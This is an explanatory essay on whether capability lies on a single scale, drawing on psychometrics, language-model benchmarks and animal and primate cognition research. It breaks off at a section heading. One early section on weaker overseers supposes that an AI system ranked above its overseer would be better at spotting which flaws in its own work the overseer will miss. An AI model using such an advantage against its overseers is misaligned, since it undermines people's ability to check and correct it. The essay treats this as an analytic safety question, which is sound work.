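# Is capability a single scale, and what does the answer mean for weaker overseers of AI?

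## What would it mean for capability to lie on a single scale?

Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, where the agent may be an animal, a person, a group or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Psychologists measure it with batteries of tests, and AI developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Much writing about advanced AI places all agents on one line, with simple animals near the bottom, people higher up and machines moving past them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this the linear model of intelligence and rejects it. The dispute matters for AI safety because people hope to check and correct systems that may rank above them on such a line, and whether a weaker agent can do that depends on what "weaker" means.

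### Two agents and two abilities

An agent's capability profile is the list of its performance levels across different abilities. Suppose agent A's profile is (9, 3) and agent B's is (5, 6). A plain average puts A first, 6 to 5.5, but if the second ability counts double, B leads, 5.67 to 5. A leads only when the first ability carries more than three sevenths of the total weight, and the scores do not determine what that weight should be.

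Another agent, C, has the profile (10, 7). C beats A and B on both abilities, so it comes first under any positive weights. C is *ahead on everything*, meaning it is at least as good as the others on every ability and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

A total ordering ranks every pair of agents as higher, lower or equal, and does so consistently, meaning that if C is above B and B is above some agent D, then C is above D. A partial ordering is consistent in the same way but leaves some pairs unranked. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on profiling language models, proves that being ahead on every ability gives only a partial ordering. This ordering ranks C above both A and B but leaves A and B unranked against each other, which is different from ranking them equal. If A and B were equal, any agent better than A would also be better than B, but an agent at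 (9.5, 3.5) is ahead of A on every ability and still behind B on the second.

A single scale of capability is a total ordering, which means that for any two systems, either one ranks higher or they tie. Any set of weights produces such an ordering, but it is harder to show that one ordering deserves more trust than the others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that none does. Someone could divide all cognitive tasks into types, weight them and compute that a system has intelligence level 3.56, but another scheme, about as plausible, would give a very different figure.

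Besides choosing weights, anyone combining abilities into one score must choose how far a strength can make up for a weakness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) combines an AI system's abilities using a formula in which one parameter controls this. At one setting, the formula gives the ordinary average. The paper adopts the setting that gives the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. At the far extreme, only the lowest score counts. For A and B with equal weights, the geometric means are 5.20 and 5.48, and the lowest scores are 3 and 5, so B overtakes A in both cases with the weights unchanged. The right setting depends on the task. Careful planning may make up for a poor memory for future errands, but excellent spatial reasoning will not enable someone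 to drive if they have never learned the movements.

The choice of tests also introduces implicit weights. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to fit one capability number to each of 179 AI models. They point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing what any model can do.

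One could try to avoid weighting the measures by ranking one agent above another if it does better on more of them, but this can produce a circle, which no scale can represent. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared older language models on a test of formal logic by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Searching over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures, they found such circles in 51 of 57 subjects. They also prove that circles cannot arise when the rankings on the separate measures fit together in certain ways, so whether a scale exists is partly a question of fact about the agents and the measures.

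### Three claims in one phrase

"This system is more intelligent than that one" can mean three things. The first is that the system is ahead on everything. The second is that abilities correlate, so that one number predicts most of a system's scores, and this system has the higher number. The third is that a single underlying capacity causes performance on all tasks, and this system has more of it. Being ahead on everything is a relation between two systems, correlation is a property of a group of systems, and a common cause is a fact about how each system works inside.

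All three hold for high jumping, at least in the idealised form that Prunty and colleagues use as an analogy. An athlete who can clear two metres clears every lower bar and fails at every much higher one. One number is then enough to describe what an athlete can jump, and the better of any two athletes clears every bar the other clears. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) state the condition for tasks of every kind. An agent is fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The more capable of two fully general agents therefore solves every task that the other solves.

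Real agents depart from the high-jump picture even within one type of puzzle. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 perceptual mazes of graded difficulty to 496 people, about 13 percent of them failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. So the picture is an ideal, and the useful question is how closely a given group of agents fits it.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

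Psychologists have asked that question about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different cognitive tests all correlated positively, a pattern now called the *positive manifold*. A correlation runs from -1 to 1. It is 0 when scores on two tests have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in an exact linear relation. The *general factor* is a statistical summary of what many test scores share. Researchers write it as g when they compare individuals within a species and G when they compare species. Its *variance share* is the fraction of the differences in test scores that it accounts for, typically 40 to 50 percent in people.

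A simple case shows where such figures come from. Take k tests, put each on a common footing so that its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, and suppose that every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r. The total variance is k. The best one-number summary, which statisticians call the first principal component and which serves here as a stand-in for the general factor, gives all tests equal weight. Its variance works out at 1 + (k - 1)r, so its share of the total is

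(1 + (k - 1)r) / k.

With six tests and r = 0.25, the share is 2.25 / 6, or 37.5 percent. With r = 0.85, it is 5.25 / 6, or 87.5 percent. Even six unrelated tests would give a share of one sixth, about 17 percent, which is the minimum to compare any reported figure against.

| Six tests, all pairs correlating equally | r = 0.25 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 37.5% | 87.5% |
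| Share left unexplained | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Typical error when guessing one score from the summary | 0.79 standard deviations | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Random pairs in which one agent is ahead on all six tests | about 13% | about 61% |

Guessing a score without any information would give a typical error of 1 standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. At r = 0.25, the summary number reduces that error by only a fifth. Most of the differences between agents lie in five other directions, each with 12.5 percent of the variance, along which agents that do better on some tests do worse on others. At r = 0.85, those five directions hold 2.5 percent each, and the summary number is a good guide to every score.

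The bottom row of the table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It shows that one number can predict scores well even when neither agent in a pair is better at everything. When that number accounts for 87.5 percent of the variance, each agent still beats the other at something in nearly four out of ten random pairs. With weaker correlations, this happens in most pairs.

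Results from AI models show the same separation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 language models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. One component accounted for 75.6 percent of the variance, which is what six tests would yield if every pair correlated at about 0.71. Yet when Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks at random, the top model changed in 38 percent of trials, and the model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark. The broad ranking was much steadier than the top place. When they dropped one benchmark, nine of the ten leading models stayed in the top ten. A single number can therefore separate strong models from weak ones while giving little help in choosing between two that are close.

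The share of variance that a single factor explains also depends on which models are tested. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH correlated at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. In a selected set of 188 better-known models, the correlation was -0.64. Sha and Zhao trace most of the reversal to model size, since large models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which makes the scores rise together in a group that mixes small and large models. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the related point that g describes a sample of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is.

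### Correlation without a common cause

To explain the correlations, Spearman proposed in 1927 that general intelligence is a stable trait that can't be observed directly but gives rise to the scores (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*). This theory needs evidence beyond the correlations themselves.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain why with two examples. Put several mediocre thermometers in various places and their readings will correlate, because temperature drives them all. The factor that a statistician extracts from the readings corresponds to a real physical quantity. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it drives none of them. Companies' results make the index what it is.

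The positive manifold fits either reading. Positive correlations would also arise if tests drew on overlapping sets of basic processes, or if abilities helped one another grow during childhood. Van der Maas and colleagues show that when abilities all help one another equally, the correlations have exactly the same pattern as if one common factor influenced every test equally. The difference hardly matters for predicting scores within the same group, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when one ability changes. If a common capacity causes all performance, raising it should lift every score. If the scale is only an index, there is no common capacity to raise, and training that improves one skill may leave the others where they were.

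### Overseers and capability gaps

Oversight means checking, judging or correcting another system's work and conduct, and the *overseer* is the person, group or AI system that does this. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees, on one ability or overall. Suppose B oversees A in the opening example. The gap is 4 points in A's favour on the first ability and 3 points in B's favour on the second. Overall, it is half a point in A's favour under equal weights, and two thirds of a point in B's favour if the second ability counts double. If the second ability is spotting errors, B is well placed to oversee A, even under weights that rank A higher overall.

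If capability lies on a single scale, an overseer lower on that scale is worse than the system at every task, including checking. The system would be better than its overseer at finding flaws in its own work and at judging which flaws the overseer will miss. Several well-known arguments about advanced AI rely on something close to a single scale. The overseer might still be able to check the system's work, since checking work can be easier than producing it, but it would have no advantage of its own. If the overseer is better at some tasks and the system at others, the outcome depends on which abilities the oversight needs.

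When tests correlate strongly, an overseer far behind the system can be almost as badly off as it would be on a strict scale. Suppose an overseer scores two standard deviations below the system on the summary number, with the same six tests and normally distributed scores. Its chance of outscoring the system on any given test is about 14 percent if the tests correlate at 0.25, but about 0.01 percent if they correlate at 0.85.

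Those odds hold only if the overseer and the system both belong to the group that supplied the correlations, and a person and a language model do not obviously belong to any one such group. Prunty and colleagues note that employers can test job applicants on specialist skills because adults share a foundation of perception, reasoning and communication, and that AI systems cannot safely be assumed to share one. Correlations among people or among AI models describe differences within each group, so they cannot show whether a person who scores below a model on most tests is also worse than the model at checking its work. Finding that out requires measuring the person and the model on the same abilities.

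## Within one species, do animals that do well on one task do well on others?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, call this pattern, known as the positive manifold, one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Full intelligence tests combine 11 to 17 measures, such as memory, spatial reasoning and basic mathematics. g usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in these measures, which requires an average correlation between pairs of about 0.34 to 0.47. The choice of tests makes only a modest difference. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, which used data from 76,783 volunteers in the UK Biobank health database, g accounted for 38.9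 percent of the variance across four tests. Versions of g built from partly different tests correlated with the original at 0.8 or more.

Within a non-human species, animals that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If scores follow a normal distribution, an animal that beats another at one task will also beat it at a second about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a correlation of 0.4, near the middle of the range for humans, the figure is 63 percent.

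### From mice to magpies

To look for a general factor (g) in a species, researchers give a group of animals the same set of tasks and check whether those that score well on one task tend to score well on the others. The main alternative is that animals have modular abilities, each specialised for one kind of problem and free to vary independently. According to *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012), results support a general factor if the same individuals do best in every domain, and modules if different individuals do best in different domains.

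Much of the evidence for a general factor comes from laboratory mice. Louis Matzel's group has repeatedly tested mice on five learning tasks. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance in those experiments. Other laboratories have reported shares as low as 22 percent, and one found no general factor. Locurto and colleagues gave 60 mice six cognitive tests and also measured their stress and activity. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cognitive tests split into three pairs, each with its own component, and that there were too few tests to tell what the components represented.

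Wild mice of another species gave a clearer negative result. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) reports tests of 143 mice, although not every mouse did every task. The tasks included opening lids to get food, pushing through a door to escape from a box, and walking around a transparent barrier. No two tasks correlated significantly, and the first component accounted for 20.4 percent of the variance, not far above the minimum of 16.7 percent for six measures. Even the two problem-solving tasks had opposite links to survival, as mice that were good at escaping from the box survived longer while mice that opened more lids died sooner.

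Among primates, the evidence is mixed. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested 22 captive cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks ranging from telling quantities apart to grabbing a swinging raisin. Scores on all 11 tasks correlated positively with a single factor, but these correlations, called loadings, ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor accounted for about 13 percent of the variance in an average task. It correctly predicted which of two monkeys did better in 64.5 percent of comparisons. Because the researchers had fitted the factor to those same comparisons, they repeated the analysis with random scores, which beat the real figure in only 2.4 percent of 10,000 simulations. The tamarins therefore probably had a general factor, but a weak one.

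Herrmann and colleagues compared chimpanzees with human children on 15 kinds of physical and social problems. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks, while the children's scores fell into three: spatial, physical and social. This is evidence against the simplest version of g, in which one factor explains everything the tests share. There could still be a general factor at a higher level, because the groups may correlate with each other.

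Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, make that point about earlier dog studies, which extracted several separate factors without testing whether they correlated. They tested 129 pet dogs on seven cognitive tasks, including remembering where food was hidden, getting treats out of a toy and learning to hold eye contact for a reward. They found two groups of abilities, problem-solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. In a second round of tests with 72 of the dogs, the best model had a common factor above both groups. This factor accounted for 30 percent of the variance, after the team had dropped measures that gave unstable scores or did not load on it. Dropping these measures somewhat inflates the figure, but the study is still the best recent evidence for a general factor in a non-human species.

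In pigeons, the result depends on whether reaction time is included. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 birds on learning pairs of pictures, short-term memory, reaction time, and reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded cues swap and the animal has to relearn. With reaction time included, two components of similar size emerged, and neither had positive loadings on every task. Without it, all loadings on the first component were positive, and that component accounted for 44 to 45 percent of the variance. One reason to exclude reaction time was that the equipment could not separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. But even without it, the "general" component was mostly memory and reversal learning, because picture learning loaded on it at only 0.25 or less and two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task.

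Blackburn and colleagues tested wild Australian magpies on three physical tasks (learning a colour, remembering a location and comparing quantities) and one social task, in which the bird had to watch a person hide food. Among the 36 birds that completed all four, the first component accounted for 41.4 percent of the variance. The social task hardly loaded on it and dominated a second component. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant. An earlier study of the same population, with four physical tasks, had found a general factor that accounted for 64.6 percent of the variance. Blackburn and colleagues suggest that magpies have separate physical and social abilities, but with only one social task, they cannot be sure that it differed from the others because it was social.

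### How a general factor can appear without one

The variance share depends on the number of tasks, so it is misleading to say, as researchers often do, that an animal species' share is close to the human 40 percent. With four tasks, an average correlation of 0.20 produces a share of 40 percent, but with 15 tasks it takes 0.36. The animal average of 0.185 from Poirier and colleagues would give a share of 39 percent with four tasks and 24 percent with 15.

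Poirier and colleagues argue more broadly that methods for reducing many scores to a few can produce spurious results when researchers misapply them. Principal component analysis uses the weights that capture as much variance as possible, so it returns a leading component even from random numbers, and a small sample makes that component larger. With 36 animals and four unrelated tasks, the first component captures about a third of the variance on average by chance alone. A popular rule is to keep any component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it captures more variance than a single task does. The first component always passes unless every correlation between the tasks is exactly zero, because the eigenvalues average exactly 1 and the first is the largest.

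In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018), 31 pheasant chicks completed nine tasks. The first factor accounted for 24 percent of the variance, no more than chance would produce. The researchers then repeated the analysis on all 84 possible sets of six tasks. In 14 of them, they found a statistically significant factor that accounted for 28 to 36 percent of the variance, in the range that other teams had reported as g. A team that had tested only one of those 14 sets could have concluded that pheasants have general intelligence. Yet in every such set that included the transparent-barrier task, that task had a negative loading, meaning that birds with high scores on the supposed general factor tended to do worse on it.

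The table compares the batteries on a common measure. The last column is calculated from the published correlations, loadings or eigenvalues. The figure for dogs is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is larger than the 30 percent above because a component also includes variance that the tasks do not share. The second pheasant study comes from the same group and used only colour-learning tasks.

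| Animals | Number tested | Measures | Share of first component | Minimum possible share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, without reaction time | up to 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Dogs | 129 | 5 | 43% | 20% | under 0.3 |
| Magpies | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.09 |
| Pheasants, colour tasks | 111 | 4 | 36% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Pheasants, mixed tasks | 31 | 9 | 24% | 11% | 0.03 |
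| Striped mice | 143 | 6 | 20% | 17% | under 0.05 |
| Tamarins | 22 | 11 | about 20% | 9% | 0.12 |

Shares of 36 to 45 percent look similar to the human figure, but the correlations behind them are well below those in human intelligence tests, with the dogs' correlations coming closest.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a general factor. Aellen and colleagues reported in 2022 that cleaner fish, a reef species, lack one. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera‑Aguirre and Sarraf reanalysed the same measurements in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (2023) and disputed that conclusion.

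### Noisy scores and bold animals

Noise in test scores lowers the correlations between them, so low correlations do not prove that abilities are independent. Repeatability measures how much differences between individuals persist from one test to another, where 1 means they persist perfectly. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species, covering both repeats of the same task and different tasks for the same ability. Average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28.

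Repeatability limits how strongly scores on two tasks can correlate. In the standard model of measurement error, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities. Scores on two tasks that drew on exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.28 if each task had a repeatability of 0.28, and at 0.15 if each had a repeatability of 0.15. The average correlation of 0.185 from Poirier and colleagues lies between these figures, so it is compatible with abilities that are closely linked but badly measured.

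Such noise can come from luck, as in the magpie study. Its memory score added up the holes that a bird searched one, two and three days after training, but on the first two of those days the birds as a group searched no better than chance, so much of the score may have been luck. Scores can also correlate weakly on tasks that look almost identical. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) had 111 pheasants learn that green rather than blue marked the food, and later that yellow rather than pink did. Learning speeds on the two versions correlated at 0.06. Troisi and colleagues (2021) list many other studies in which tasks meant to measure the same ability barely agreed, especially for associative learning, the linking of a cue with an outcome. If two measures of one ability do not agree,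 a low correlation between measures of different abilities reveals little about how the abilities are related.

Other problems push correlations up. A hungry or bold animal may engage more readily with every task, which would raise its scores together for reasons that have little to do with cognition. Bognár and colleagues found that their common factor in dogs correlated at 0.47 with activity in an unfamiliar room and at 0.46 with a preference for new toys. They count this in the factor's favour, because exploratory animals of many species tend to do better on cognitive tests. But the same correlations would arise if active dogs tried harder, and one of the five measures behind the factor was persistence with a food toy. There is better evidence that the factor reflects cognition: dogs with higher scores on it also learned faster in a task outside the original set (a correlation of 0.42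 in 59 dogs). Learning speed was measured as the number of trials a dog needed before it consistently ran faster to a plate on the rewarded side than to one on the empty side.

In magpies, neither body mass, foraging effort nor the time a bird took to approach a task predicted its scores, so motivation seems an unlikely explanation for the magpies' correlations. But those correlations were among the weakest. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025), a review of research on individual differences, describes separating cognition from motivation, emotion and chance as a major unsolved problem, particularly in the wild. The animals that complete every task may also differ from the rest. Only 31 of 200 pheasants completed all nine, and they may have been unusually curious or hungry.

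Age can also create correlations, as model size did among language models. If old animals are worse at everything, a group of mixed ages will show a general factor even when abilities are unrelated among animals of the same age. In the dogs, age explains little of the general factor, whose share fell only from 30.0 to 28.1 percent when the researchers controlled for age.

Finally, a battery may be less varied than it looks. Blackburn and colleagues note that most tasks in mouse batteries probably rely on spatial cognition, so the common factor could be a spatial ability. Similarly, Van Horik and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 36 percent of the variance in pheasants' performance on colour tasks, and they named it *a*, for associative learning, rather than g. Most animal tasks require learning which cue or action leads to food, so some reported cases of g may be *a*.

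### Four explanations of g

Suppose better tests confirmed a modest positive manifold in some species, with scores on every pair of tasks correlating at about 0.185. At least four mechanisms could produce this pattern.

The simplest explanation is a single causal capacity that contributes to every task. If it accounts for 18.5 percent of the variance in each score, and nothing else is shared, then every pair of tasks correlates at 0.185. Such a capacity could exist alongside specialised abilities. Banerjee and colleagues argue that some low-level property of brain tissue could vary between individuals and make all of an animal's modules work better or worse, just as faster memory chips speed up programs that have no code in common. On this view, g describes how individuals differ, and modules describe how each mind is organised. Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017) use the same distinction to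 argue, in reply to a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and that finding it does not justify conclusions about how cognition works or evolved.

A second possibility is that tasks share a few identifiable processes, such as attention, working memory and processing speed, though no single process has to be involved in every task. For example, one task might need attention and memory, another memory and speed, and a third speed and attention. If the processes vary independently and matter equally, every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5, and the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance. A smaller overlap would give a correlation of 0.185. Flaim and Blaisdell also describe a version by Kovacs and Conway in which a weakness in one process limits performance that depends on other abilities.

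The sampling theory, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, breaks the overlap into much smaller pieces. Suppose a brain has thousands of tiny components that vary independently, and each task uses a random 18.5 percent of them. Any two tasks will then share, on average, 18.5 percent of the components they each use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.185. The general factor here is roughly the average quality of the components, so it is a real summary of them but not a separate thing in the brain.

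In the fourth explanation, abilities start out independent and strengthen one another during development. For example, better attention helps an animal learn, and what it learns helps it direct its attention. Suppose each of six abilities has its own independent limit and ends up at that limit plus 6 percent of the level of each of the other five. In adults, the six will correlate at about 0.18, even though they started with no common cause.

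All four mechanisms can produce the same correlations, so researchers could not tell them apart by testing more animals on more tasks just once. They could do so by changing one ability experimentally, or by testing the same animals repeatedly as they grow.

| Explanation | If training improves one ability | As animals grow up |
|---|---|---|
| Single capacity | Other abilities stay the same, unless the training raised the capacity itself | Correlations are present as soon as the capacity matters |
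| A few shared processes | Tasks that use the trained process improve, and others do not | Correlations change only if tasks come to rely on different processes |
| Many small components | Other tasks improve slightly, in proportion to the components they share | Correlations need not change |
| Mutual strengthening | Improvement spreads to other abilities over time | Correlations start near zero and rise |

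The reverse experiment would be to weaken one process temporarily. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that causal experiments on g are feasible only in animals, and they chose pigeon tasks for which researchers know something about the brain areas involved. One such area, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is the avian counterpart of the mammalian prefrontal cortex and supports short-term memory. If suppressing it lowered scores on every task, with the largest drops on the tasks that load most heavily on g, that would favour a single capacity or a bottleneck. A drop only on tasks with a memory component would favour a few shared processes.

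Mutual strengthening can also be tested by comparing animals at different ages. The pheasant chicks with an average correlation of 0.03 were only four to eight weeks old and had been raised under identical conditions. Mutual strengthening predicts near-zero correlations in animals this young, but noisy tests would also produce them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to give the same birds several versions of each task as chicks and again as adults. Mutual strengthening predicts that correlations between different abilities will rise with age, even if the tests are no more repeatable in adults than in chicks.

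## Can species be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Ranking species requires evidence of G, the general factor between species. G can exist without g, the general factor within a species. Suppose memory and problem-solving are unrelated among the members of every species, but species with larger brains do better on both. G would then be strong even though there was no g. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) therefore ask researchers to validate the two separately.

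Among primates, the evidence for G (general intelligence compared across species) is better than the evidence for g (general intelligence compared across individuals of one species). Great apes outperform monkeys and lemurs on a wide range of problems, and the same few species tend to rank near the top. But some pairs of species swap places when the task changes, so the ranking is rough, and least reliable for species that are close together in it.

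### Evidence that some primates are generally more capable

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) pooled decades of published experiments on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). The experiments used 30 procedures covering nine types of problem, such as using tools, remembering where food was hidden, and moving food around obstacles. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to slide food off bent wires of 40 different shapes, and the chimpanzees did better on every type. The researchers ranked the genera within each procedure and found that the same genera repeatedly ranked higher than others. Great apes outperformed the other lineages, and no genus did especially well on any one type of problem.

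An animal may fail a test because it cannot see the objects clearly, handles them clumsily or is not hungry. In another bent-wire experiment, most of the squirrel monkeys never tried to solve the problem, so Deaner and colleagues left them out of that ranking. A genus that leads on many unrelated types of problem is less likely to owe its lead to any one of these factors.

Later papers usually report that a single factor accounted for about 85 percent of the variance. Burkart and colleagues give that figure in a table, but write in their text that the factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the rankings. The difference is small in practice, since a factor that puts 85 percent of pairs in the right order accounts for about 79 percent of the variance if scores follow a normal distribution. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 40 percent of variance that human g typically accounts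 for, because averaging over many animals removes much of the noise that weakens correlations between individuals.

The data behind the figure are uneven. Macaques appear in more than 20 of the 30 procedures, while eight of the 24 genera appear in only one. A genus with a single result cannot show a special strength, because there is no other result to compare it with. The ranking rules also created some of the order. When genus A scored significantly higher than genus C, and genus B fell between them without differing significantly from either, Deaner and colleagues generally ranked them A, B, C, although the data left B's position uncertain. They called the idea of ranking animals on a single dimension of intelligence "flawed" and claimed only that some primates have an ability, or several, that helps in many situations.

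Simon Reader and colleagues reached a similar result in 2011 from records of behaviour rather than laboratory tests. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) describes how they counted published reports, across 62 primate species, of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food such as nuts or grubs). One component accounted for 65 percent of the variance in these five measures, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, three times the 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found within species. Diet and group size fell on a separate component.

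Counts of published reports are obviously biased, for example because scientists give chimpanzees more attention. Reader's team corrected for research effort, but Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, point out that the team did not correct for the number of animals observed. An observer of a larger group has more chances per hour to see every kind of behaviour, which would raise all the counts together. This bias cannot fully explain why the counts rise together, because these field measures also correlate with the general factor that Deaner and colleagues derived from captive animals.

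A few exceptional species may produce much of the correlation. According to Lefebvre, common chimpanzees alone accounted for 60 percent of the recorded primate innovations. After correction for research effort, chimpanzees and orangutans were still about 3 to 4 standard deviations above the primate average on both innovation and social learning. In a sample of 62 species, two species that are each 3.5 standard deviations above average on both measures contribute 0.40 to the correlation. A high G could therefore reflect a few species that score far above the rest, with little clear order among the others.

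### The same tests for seven species

Amici and colleagues, in *A Modular Mind?*, used data on individual animals and gave every species similar tests. They analysed 99 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks covered four domains:

| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Inhibition | Passing up a small reward now for a larger one later |
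| Memory | Finding food under one of three cups after 30 minutes |
| Transposition | Following a baited cup after it changes places with another |
| Support | Pulling the string or cloth that will bring the food closer |

The model split each animal's performance into parts. One part was the overall level of its species, which would reflect G. Another was any extra strength or weakness the species had in a particular domain. This domain part would be zero if a single scale captured all the differences between species, but it accounted for 17 percent of the variance, the same share as the overall level. The remaining 66 percent was error, which is unsurprising when many tasks gave each animal only one to six trials. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species were small, at less than 4 percent in the models that included them.

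To check whether their domain effects depended on using individual data, Amici and colleagues reran the analysis on rankings of species averages, the kind of data that Deaner and colleagues had used. Averaging removed noise, so the overall species effect rose to 24 percent and the domain effect to 32 percent. Using individual data therefore explains why so much of the variance in the main analysis was error, but not why the two studies disagreed about domains.

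Amici and colleagues think that the choice and coverage of tasks mattered more. The earlier study had almost no tests of inhibition, a domain in which orangutans did especially well. It did include tests of tool use and of learning to tell objects apart, at which great apes usually do better than monkeys. The newer study also tested every species in a similar range of domains, so missing data would not hide a contrast between a species' strengths and weaknesses.

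The seven species had all done well in the earlier ranking, so they were also more alike than the 24 genera. When general ability varies less, a general factor explains a smaller share of the variation in performance. But for this alone to explain the fall from 85 to 24 percent, the seven species would have to be spread about a quarter as widely in general ability as the 24 genera. That seems too narrow for a group containing both great apes and macaques, although this is only a rough check because the two models differ.

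A weakness of the study is that different people tested different species. When Amici and colleagues kept only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, the domain effect still accounted for 13 percent of the variance. The boundaries between domains were less certain. The model fitted somewhat better when the researchers divided the tasks into six domains, for example by separating short-term from long-term memory, but they kept the four used in earlier research.

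### What one reversal rules out

Capuchins did better than macaques on the support tasks but worse on transposition, and the model gave each difference a probability above 99 percent. No single ranking of the two species can therefore hold for every task, and which has the better average depends on how much weight each task gets.

Species can change order from one task to another even when scores on the two tasks are strongly correlated. Suppose five species finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one task, and the top two trade places on another. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is still 0.9. If scores on two tasks correlate at 0.85 and follow a normal distribution, about 18 percent of pairs will change order between tasks. With 24 genera, that is about 49 of the 276 possible pairs. So Deaner and colleagues could be right about a broad general difference among genera even if dozens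 of pairs change order.

Two differences in score establish a reversal only if both are larger than chance would produce and both come from the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. A species could instead lose on one task because of poor eyesight and win on the other because of nimble hands.

Birds that store food are a well-known case of a specialised strength. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides thousands of seeds in autumn and digs them up over the following months. In 1995, Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay in tests where the birds pecked keys instead of searching for buried seeds. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations but had no such advantage in remembering colours. Natural selection seems to have improved their memory for places without making them better at everything. But Burkart and colleagues add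 that an ability that evolved for one purpose sometimes carries over to others, fully or in part.

The most famous supposed case of an animal outperforming people on a mental task is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered across a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 percent of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, Ayumu still scored about 80 percent, while the students fell to about 40 percent.

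Ayumu, however, had practised far more than the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and they matched his accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who substantially outperformed him. These replies remove the evidence that chimpanzees have better memory of this kind than people. Ayumu is also a poor guide to chimpanzees in general, because he was one unusually successful animal. Martins and Di Paolo, in a commentary published with Burkart's review, still cited the 2007 study as a sign that chimpanzees may surpass people in spatial working memory, without mentioning practice.

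Comparisons among primates provide stronger examples. Burkart and colleagues report that marmosets and tamarins outperform capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but do worse on physical ones. Outside the primates, hyenas match large monkeys in social cognition, but there is no evidence that their other abilities are comparably strong.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

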